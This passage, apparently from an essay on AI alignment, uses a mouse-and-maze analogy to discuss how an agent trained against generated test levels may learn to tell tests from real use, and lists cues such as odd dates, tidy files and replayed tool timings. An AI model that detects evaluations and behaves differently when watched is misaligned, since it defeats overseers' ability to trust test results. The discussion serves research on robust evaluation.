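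However, the mouse can respond to the correction either by seeking the cheese everywhere or by requiring stronger evidence before it treats a maze as real. In the second case, each correction makes the mouse better at recognising generated levels without changing its goal, and the adversary has to find a more convincing maze. The adversary must also remove every cue that separates generated levels from real ones, such as an unlikely date or an oddly tidy set of files, because the learner needs only one to tell them apart.

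Designers can reduce the number of cues by building levels from recordings of real use instead of inventing them. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) is relevant if the recordings are a random sample of the environments the agent will meet. It gives the number of randomly sampled environments a learner needs to do reasonably well across a family of them, including those it never saw. The number depends on a measure of how many distinct patterns of success and failure the learner's possible rules can produce across environments. But a replayed recording may differ from live use in some detail, such as a tool that responds too quickly, and an agent that has learned to rely on that detail would pass every test built from the recordings.
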